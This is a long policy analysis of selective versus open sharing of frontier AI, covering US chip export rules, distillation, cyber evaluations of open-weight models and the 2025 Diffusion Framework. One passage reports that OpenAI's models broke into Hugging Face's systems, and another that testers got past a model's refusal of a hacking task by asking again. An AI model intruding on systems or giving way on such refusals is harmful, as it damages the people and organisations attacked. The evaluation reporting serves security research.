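Foreign subsidiaries are a third route. A Chinese company can own a firm in Southeast Asia that buys chips in its own name. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the 2025 diffusion framework, exporters could think that shipments to most countries no longer needed a licence, whoever owned the buyer. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that a licence was still required if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That requirement was older than the framework and still applied after enforcement of the framework ended. Sales through subsidiaries are harder to count than smuggling, because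 an exporter who believed a sale was legal had no reason to hide or report it.

BIS wrote a broader rule in September 2025 on affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. It suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so the rule was not in effect when BIS had to issue its guidance on subsidiaries.

### Training on another model's answers

Ee and Kraprayoon call distillation "profoundly difficult to stop." One reason is that providers of hosted models cannot be sure who their customers are. Just Security points out that users can falsify their location and hide their identity. Suspicious questions are also hard to block, because a question useful for training a rival model may look like an ordinary request for help with mathematics or programming.

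Distillation's contribution to a rival's progress is hard to measure. Customs records can reveal missing servers, but if a rival's model improves, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gain came from copied answers and how much from the rival's own research. Distillation also requires the rival to have its own compute, so chip controls limit what it can do with the answers.

A provider that shares a model with only 50 vetted organisations can set limits for each and investigate unusual use. This is much harder when the model is on general sale to millions of customers. Restricting access to chosen partners should therefore reduce distillation, but the protection weakens if a partner resells access or builds the model into a product for the public.

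### Remedies and their status in late 2026

The most important recent change is the BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing performance, equal to roughly 750 H100s, and BIS adds together the compute of data centres that share work over a network. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions."

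| Remedy | Status in early December 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips used to serve Chinese-owned cloud customers | In force since 19 November; public comments open until 19 January 2027 | Customers that hide their owners, and use below the threshold |
| Licences for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers | In force since 19 November | Brokers who move to other countries |
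| Licences based on where a buyer's parent company is | In force; BIS confirmed this on 31 May | Ownership through intermediaries |
| Customer checks by Chinese buyers of licensed chips | A condition of certain licences since January | False documents, and buyers with little reason to check carefully |
| Chip location verification | Not among the main changes in the November rule | Remote use of a chip that has not moved |
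| A register of chips with random inspections | A proposal for an international agreement | Remote use, and chips that move between inspections |

To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place can send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This would help an exporter notice that a server sold to Malaysia had left the country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspections to confirm that nobody has tampered with such features. But a server in Malaysia would still pass the location check if a Chinese company rented it, so exporters need to check both where the chips are and who is using them.

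American policy towards China makes these remedies harder to justify to partners. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licences for chip sales to China with case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. Even with these substantial conditions, a Malaysian official could fairly ask why a local data centre should turn away Chinese customers when an American company may sell chips to China. McGuire made a similar complaint in June, when Canadians could not use Anthropic's newest models but loopholes still let chips reach China.

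### How leakage grows with the number of partners

A simple model shows why a government might want some partners but not many. Suppose it is deciding how many allies may hold a copy of a model's weights. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from data:

- Each partner has a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others.
- A leak costs the sharer 100 units. A second leak costs nothing more, because the rival already has the file.
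- The best partner brings a benefit of 10 units a year, and each further partner brings 15 percent less than the one before.

If *p* is each partner's chance of leaking and *n* is the number of partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The *n*th partner adds an expected loss of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the loss from a leak (100) multiplied by the chance that this partner leaks and no earlier partner does.

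| Partners | Chance of at least one leak | Benefit from the last partner | Expected loss added by the last partner | Total benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.2 | 1.8 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| 12 | 21.5% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35.7 |
| 13 | 23.1% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| 50 | 63.6% | Almost 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

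The twelfth partner is the last one worth adding. The net benefit barely changes between 10 and 13 partners, but with 50 partners the risk of a leak cancels nearly all the benefit of sharing. If each partner's chance of leaking were 5 percent, the government should stop at seven partners, while at 1 percent it could have 16.

One careless partner can matter more than several careful ones. If the government already has ten partners and adds one with a 20 percent chance of leaking, the expected loss rises by about 16 units, more than even the best partner adds in benefit.

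The result depends heavily on the assumption that each new partner brings less benefit than the last. If every partner brought the same benefit, the case for adding another would get stronger as the group grew, because a leak would already be likely and one more partner would make little difference. The government should then share with nobody or with everyone it could. The model also assumes that a leak is all or nothing, which is reasonable for weights but not for chips, since every smuggled chip adds to a rival's compute. If each leak did as much damage as the last, the government should stop at ten partners.

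Rivals may also get the capability without a leak, by developing it themselves or downloading an open-weight substitute. If there were a 50% chance of this, the expected loss from a partner's leak would halve and the best number of partners would rise from 12 to 17. A government could therefore reasonably start with a small group and expand it as its lead shrinks.

Real leaks are not independent, either, because several partners may use the same broker or the same flawed security software, and a rival will look for the partner with the weakest defences. A government using this model would need to estimate the risk for each partner and each route separately.

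### What sharing returns

The last premise is that partners give back more than the sharer would gain by keeping everything at home. Revenue is the simplest return. Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale, so foreign customers help pay for it at little extra expense. But selling to anyone outside a few banned countries would usually earn more than sharing only with a vetted group, so revenue is a weak argument for selecting partners, even though it is a good one against keeping the technology at home.

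Joint defence is a better reason to select partners. Companies and governments in different countries use the same operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries, so a foreign partner's repairs also protect the country that shared the model. Partners can also contribute knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos in April and published its evaluation, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, even though much of the world's important digital infrastructure is elsewhere. R Street reports that Glasswing had grown to about 200 partners by June, when Anthropic paused the rollout because of the federal order on foreign nationals.

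Most countries remained outside the sharing arrangements. Chatham House describes concern about a global gap in which only a few governments and companies have the strongest defensive tools. This gap can also hurt the country that shares, because attackers can use computers in poorly defended countries to reach targets elsewhere. Even inside partner countries, hospitals and water companies may gain little, since many lack the staff to run a powerful model. Ee and Kraprayoon propose giving them finished tools and help from engineers instead of direct access to a model. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the companies' own schemes are too limited and that the American government should lead a larger effort.

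Partners also help keep the technology away from rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods it considers has six to 59 manufacturers. Some of these chip companies are outside the United States, so American controls work much better when the governments of their home countries cooperate. Sharing gives those governments a reason to cooperate, though a country with the only supplier of an essential machine can also demand a lot in return.

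The same paper suggests using access to gain influence. Countries would receive advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard and accepted international monitoring. Nuclear trade is a precedent, but that system took decades to build. The paper also assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend on huge amounts of compute. Influence also depends on how much a partner needs the technology and how long it expects to have it. A government that fears losing access will be reluctant to change its laws in return, and one that can download a good enough model has less reason to accept the conditions.

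## Open diffusion: how it works and the case for it

Open diffusion limits what selective sharing can do, because it gives rivals and partners a substitute they can download. Many companies and some officials also think it is the better strategy.

### How published weights spread

A developer puts the model's weights online, usually with a technical report and software for running them. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). TechInformed notes that K3's custom licence lets other companies run the model on their own machines. An organisation with enough hardware can run its own copy, and everyone else can rent one from a hosting company. Every host offers the same weights, so hosts have to compete on price and speed.

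Users can retrain their copy on their own documents or for one narrow job. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists other benefits: no data goes back to the developer, and the user has a stable base that no provider can change or retire.

Publishing can also bring influence. Programmers who get used to one family of models build tools and products around it, which makes it the easiest for newcomers to adopt. The office of Senator Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that foreign customers should build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies." The letter cites one report's estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace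 for hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That ranking excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use.

This kind of influence is much weaker than the control a provider has over customers who use a model it hosts. Moonshot cannot threaten to switch off a copy of K3 in Jakarta, and the company running that copy can replace it with another open model without asking anyone.

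### Economic gain from wide use

Supporters of openness argue that a country gains more from using AI widely than from owning the best model. The fullest American case for this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement that more than 200 companies eventually signed. The signatories want organisations to use cheap, specialised models for most tasks and pay for frontier models only when a problem requires them.

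AISI found large price differences between open and closed models of similar hacking ability. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the cost of running an open model elsewhere may differ.

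However, the gain goes to everyone. A factory in Shenzhen can download an American model as easily as one in Ohio, so publishing a model improves a country's relative position only if its own firms adopt it faster or sell products or services that go with it. Some signatories sell such products or services. Fortune (2026) points out that open models could increase worldwide use of AI and therefore sales for companies in the coalition, which includes the chipmaker Nvidia. Closed developers, by contrast, need revenue from customers to recover the cost of training, and free substitutes take some of that revenue.

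The economic argument for open models is strongest below the frontier. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will spread mainly in repetitive, automated work. If these forecasts are right, a government could leave most models open and limit only the most capable ones to chosen partners without giving up much economic growth.

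### Inspection and defence by outsiders

The joint statement also makes a security argument. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. Publishing weights lets many more researchers test a model and repair its weaknesses, and gives defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems in July 2026.

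The signatories compare this with open-source software, whose users have found and fixed many flaws. The comparison only partly fits, because a programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but researchers still struggle to predict a model's behavior from its numerical weights.

Attackers can adapt the model too. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor use, block dangerous requests or ban accounts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after publication until somebody retrains it, which is often easy. AISI did not need to retrain the models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous and advises users to set explicit limits. Every operator has to set these limits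 separately.

A safeguard can survive publication better if the developer builds it in during training. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. K3 had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed only a small part of the new model's gain.

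Whether defenders or attackers benefit more depends on the field. Anthropic doubts the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily favours defence, and gives biology as its main example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. A software company can patch a flaw in days, but patching often takes much longer, as it did after Project Glasswing.

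### Supply that nobody can cut off

A third argument is about reliability. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, and the public could not use one of them, Fable 5, for 18 days. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes companies and governments towards Chinese suppliers, which could then gain influence over technical standards (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand similarly warned that customers "will plan around that uncertainty" by delaying projects or adopting Chinese systems (Fortune, 2026).

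These are predictions, and there is less evidence that customers have switched for this reason. Fortune's example, the delivery company DoorDash, plans to send routine analysis to Chinese open models because they are much cheaper. It plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider, which it still trusts more with its secrets.

Open models also carry political risk. The publisher can keep the next version private, and the user's own government can forbid or discourage the model's use. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights, used as a hedge, are both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

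Rasser's remedy is a new agency, created by Congress, rather than open diffusion. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release and could restrict them in an emergency, subject to deadlines and the courts. A sharer that followed predictable rules could therefore answer much of this argument without publishing anything.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most useful test of how dangerous an open model had become. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights.

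One of their two tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and records how far it gets towards a working attack. Early milestones include crashing the program. Later ones include reading and writing its memory at will and controlling what it does next. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

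The other test, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
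| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3's 32 percent score on ExploitBench came entirely from the earlier milestones. K3 clearly beat GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model a month before. The evaluators also concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

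The assessment has several limits:

- **Few tests.** Moonshot's hosting arrangements led the institutes to run only a selection of their tests, and K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone.
- **Few attempts.** One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The closed models' six and seven successes come from earlier tests.
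- **An easy target.** The simulated network had a deliberate route to the goal. It had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms.
- **Different safeguards.** K3's own safeguards were on, unlike those of the closed models, and did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The difference in safeguards matters most for policy. The institutes tested the closed models with their filters removed, but a criminal who subscribes to one still faces those filters. Anyone who downloads K3 gets roughly the model the institutes tested. The gap between what attackers can do with closed models and with K3 is therefore smaller than the table suggests. Users may also be able to make an open model better at hacking by retraining it, which the institutes did not try.

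By October 2026 open models could do more. When a browser maker publishes the code for a repair, attackers can study it before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report that GLM 5.3, a later version of GLM, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The July test used a different browser and method, so the two results do not measure a rate of progress. Still, three months after K3 failed to take full control of V8, attackers could download a model that built complete browser attacks from published repairs.

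### How far open models lag in December 2026

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, measures how many days open models are behind closed ones. For each open model, he finds the date when a public closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

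Measuring the lag on release day makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July, and if no other open model had overtaken it, the gap would have grown to about 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it.

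Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of general capability. For hacking, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models during most of 2025. AISI warned that its estimates did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in closed models in April 2026.

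The measured lag also depends on the test. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to performance on new work. Most recent figures fall between three and seven months, but none measures what K3.1 Pro can do in a real attack.

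### China's releases and the Chinese state

Official Chinese policy favours openness. In July 2025 the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supports open-source communities across borders, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for open-source projects with international influence and encourage universities to give students credit for contributing to them. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented China as the leader on "openness", according to Fortune (2026).

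These texts encourage companies to publish but do not order them to release any particular model. Xi spoke the day after Moonshot launched K3. The timing suited both, but it does not show that the government directed the release.

The companies have enough reasons of their own to publish their models. Moonshot said that publishing K3 would lower barriers, encourage innovation and give users more privacy. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests a commercial motive, since other companies can run K3 on their own machines and the model can therefore spread far beyond Moonshot's computing capacity. This is especially useful to a Chinese company because American controls limit how many chips it can buy. DW also links the controls to the Chinese industry's preference for open models built on "good enough" technology. If this is right, the controls have helped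 create the open competition that now weakens selective sharing.

Critics see more state involvement. Cotton's office attributes an "aggressive AI diffusion strategy" to "Communist China", and Anthropic describes large distillation operations by Chinese companies as state-backed. Even if Anthropic is right, its claim is about how the companies train their models, not why they publish them.

Chinese companies are also selective about which weights they release and when. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and presented it as a rival to the best American models. Moonshot does release its best models, but after a delay. It offered K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed K3.1 Pro as proprietary at its October launch. A company that can sell a model at a high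 price has a reason to keep it private, so Chinese companies may become less open as their models improve.

### The American debate of July and August 2026

Kimi K3 revived an argument the Trump administration had already had in private. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Officials also considered a security advisory against Chinese models and an order making American hosts liable for breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation stopped all three plans, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left.

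David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed labs for the renewed pressure, writing on 19 July that they wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition." Three days later, nearly 200 companies in the new Little Tech Association, including the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and other officials. The companies warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked instead for targeted safeguards, strong American open models, and continued access to open models "already available worldwide" (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*).

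The joint statement followed on 24 July. It had 32 signatories at first (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026) and 235 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories asked for better access to compute and no premature restrictions on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. The statement did not mention China or Moonshot, so a company could sign without taking a position on Chinese models.

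Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals from using the models or the Chinese government from building secret ones. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

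OpenAI signed the statement, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism." Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, while many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on other companies' models.

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for voluntary tests before release. The framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open ones after release, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving out open models was practical with regard to China, because Moonshot and Alibaba had little reason to volunteer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave another explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He said the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly"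 than of Chinese competition.

The exemption is backwards on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw published weights and so open models need testing before release more than closed ones do. Its best defence is that open models were still less capable than closed ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

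The exemption was not firmly settled even then. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the same meetings that they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to add them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Lobbying continued, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

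### What open models leave for selective sharing to achieve

A partner will accept a sharer's conditions only if it ends up better off than it would with the best open model. A simple calculation shows how much the sharer can ask for. Let *F* be the yearly value of the sharer's frontier model to the partner and *O* the value of the best open model. Let *q* be the chance that the sharer cuts off access, and *S* the cost of switching to the open model if that happens. For simplicity, any cut-off comes at the start of the year. The partner should accept if the yearly cost of the conditions is less than

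(1 − *q*) × (*F* − *O*) − *q* × *S*

The table sets *F* at 100 and *S* at 30. The numbers are illustrative.

| Value of the best open model | Highest acceptable cost with a 5% chance of cut-off | With a 20% chance | With a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| 80 | 17.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 3.25 | Partner refuses even without conditions | Partner refuses even without conditions |

A government can be in different rows for different tasks. For sorting invoices, an open model may be nearly as useful as a frontier model, so a sharer can demand almost nothing in return. In July 2026, the best open model was far behind the frontier at developing browser exploits, so a defender had good reason to accept strict conditions. Selective sharing has the most to offer where the gap is wide, and a sharer that attaches the same conditions to every use of a model will first lose the customers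 who use it for routine tasks.

Unreliability weakens a sharer's bargaining power in much the same way as a better open model does. A partner that keeps an open model ready as a fallback can switch more easily, so it can risk accepting more conditions from the sharer.

Open models also limit how long excluding rivals can hold them back. At the patching rate implied by VulnCheck's data, defenders with a lead of three to seven months would fix only about 5 to 11 percent of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic expected to find. The United States cannot lengthen that lead by restricting its own companies' open models, because the best open model in December 2026 was Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American open model.

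## Choosing countries by a published rule: the 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an attempt to sort the world's countries by formula. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, unless they qualified for one of several exceptions. The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply, and data-centre operators had until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

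### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, shows how the sorting worked:

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied group | The United States and 18 allies | No licence for buyers located and headquartered in the group, once they certify how they will use the chips | No licence for companies headquartered in the group, if they store the weights securely |
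| Middle group | Every country not in the other two | BIS normally approves licences until the country reaches its cap, then refuses them | BIS normally refuses |
| Embargoed countries | China, Macau and countries under American arms embargoes | BIS normally refuses | BIS normally refuses |

Six of the 18 allies were outside Europe: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The other 12 were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of capped countries at about 120. That looks low, since subtracting the other two groups from the 193 United Nations members leaves about 150.

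Whether a buyer needed a licence would have depended on its ownership as well as its location, as it already did for subsidiaries of Chinese companies. An Indian company's German subsidiary would have needed a licence that a German company would not.

### The country cap in chips

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, take the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from getting a higher rating just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's most powerful version of the H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is

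1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The result is so close to 50,000 that the drafters probably started from that round number. Epoch AI estimates that the American developer xAI alone had about thirteen times that much compute at the end of 2025. Because the cap limited total performance, a country that bought chips with twice the H100's performance could have had only half as many.

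The cap counted only chips that BIS licensed from 2025 onwards. It covered the whole three-year period, so early applicants could have used up a country's entire allowance. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100 percent, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving assurances to the United States. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had done so was empty.

Any company outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single buyer, so a firm could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Chips bought under this allowance would not have counted towards the country's cap, because they needed no licence. The cap would have affected a company planning a large data centre, but probably not a university or hospital in Portugal or India.

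### Approved data-centre operators

Operators could avoid the country caps by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance. The rule created two kinds of approval for data centres.

Companies headquartered in the allied group could apply for universal approval, which let them build in any country that was not under embargo. BIS promised to decide on complete applications within 30 days. An approved company only had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site, but the rule limited the share of its computing power that it could put in different places.

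National approval was open to companies from both the allied and middle groups, and each approval covered one country. An approved company had its own allowance in that country, separate from the country's cap. The allowance began at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. A single approved company could therefore eventually have more than six times as many chips in a country as all the licensed buyers there combined. National approval generally required an arrangement between the host government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the approval if either government ended the arrangement.

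The conditions were strict. Operators had to:

- meet American federal security standards for highly sensitive data, with an outside assessor checking every year;
- have no windows in server areas, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response;
- vet staff, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country;
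- stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies;
- report their stock of chips to BIS twice a year, and plan for preventing anyone from seizing them.

An applicant for national approval also had to show that it could verify its chips were still in the country, for instance by timing their signals to nearby secure servers. These were continuing conditions of the kind described earlier for selective sharing, and BIS could enforce them by revoking an approval and refusing further chips.

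### Worked example: an American company with a million H100s

A universal operator could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. If it was American, it also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. For an American cloud company that owned a million H100s and no other advanced chips, the limits would have been:

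| Location | Limit on share | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |
| The 18 allies together | Whatever the other limits leave | Up to 500,000, minus the chips in the middle group |
| Embargoed countries | None | 0 |

To place as many chips as possible in the middle group, the company could put 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia and the remaining 40,000 in Poland. It would then keep 500,000 at home and have 250,000 left for allied countries. It would need at least four middle-group countries, because three at the 7 percent limit could take only 210,000.

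If demand in India then grew, the company would have to add 93,000 chips elsewhere for every 7,000 it added there. Large companies could therefore offer far more chips to a middle-group country than small ones could. A company with 100,000 chips in total could have placed only 7,000 in India.

The 70,000 chips that this company could have put in India are more than India's cap of 50,000. Four American companies of this size could together have put 280,000 there. The rule therefore left middle-group countries with access to a lot of compute if American or allied companies owned most of it, or if their own governments reached an arrangement with Washington. Because of the 7 percent limit, no middle-group government could have seized or shut down more than that share of such a company's computing power.

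### The control on closed weights

According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the control on model weights applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fifty thousand H100s, one country's cap, could do that much training in about two months. Each chip can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at best. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the time needed is

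10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

The cap alone would not have stopped a middle-group country from training a model of this size. BIS separately barred approved operators from training one without permission outside the allied group, or for customers headquartered outside it. The operators could still fine-tune such a model with up to a quarter of the computing operations used in its original training.

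The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) explains that the weights were subject to American law if the developer had used chips covered by American export controls. Most serious AI developers outside China use such chips. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian partner, and BIS would normally have refused the licence.

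These limits did not apply to hosted access. The conditions for approved operators explicitly allowed customers to send prompts to models or rent chips to run them, unless the US government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. An Indian bank, for example, could use an American company's best model over the internet but could not obtain its weights.

The control did not cover open weights, and the conditions for data centres stated that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights". This matched long-standing practice, since American export rules generally do not apply to published information. It also followed earlier advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor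 the risks of open models but not restrict them immediately. The exclusion also had a practical reason, because a developer that publishes a model cannot choose who receives it.

BIS also exempted any closed model that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model, so each stronger open model could raise the threshold above 10^26. This made sense insofar as withholding a model achieves little when anyone can download one just as good. But it also meant a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a better model. An American developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to a company in Singapore could also lawfully have published them.

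### How BIS seems to have chosen the 18 allies

The regulatory text lists the allied group by name and gives no test that another country could pass to join it. Milbank reports that BIS had judged the 18 to present a low risk of diversion. Comparing the list with more familiar ones shows how far that explanation goes:

| Possible criterion | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
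| Alliance with the United States | The inclusion of Japan, South Korea, Australia and 12 members of NATO | The exclusion of 19 other NATO members, including Poland and Portugal, and the inclusion of neutral Ireland |
| Membership of the European Union | The inclusion of 10 members | The exclusion of the other 17 |
| Membership of Country Group A:5, BIS's existing list of favoured destinations | The inclusion of every ally except Taiwan | The exclusion of Poland, Switzerland and India, which are also on that list |
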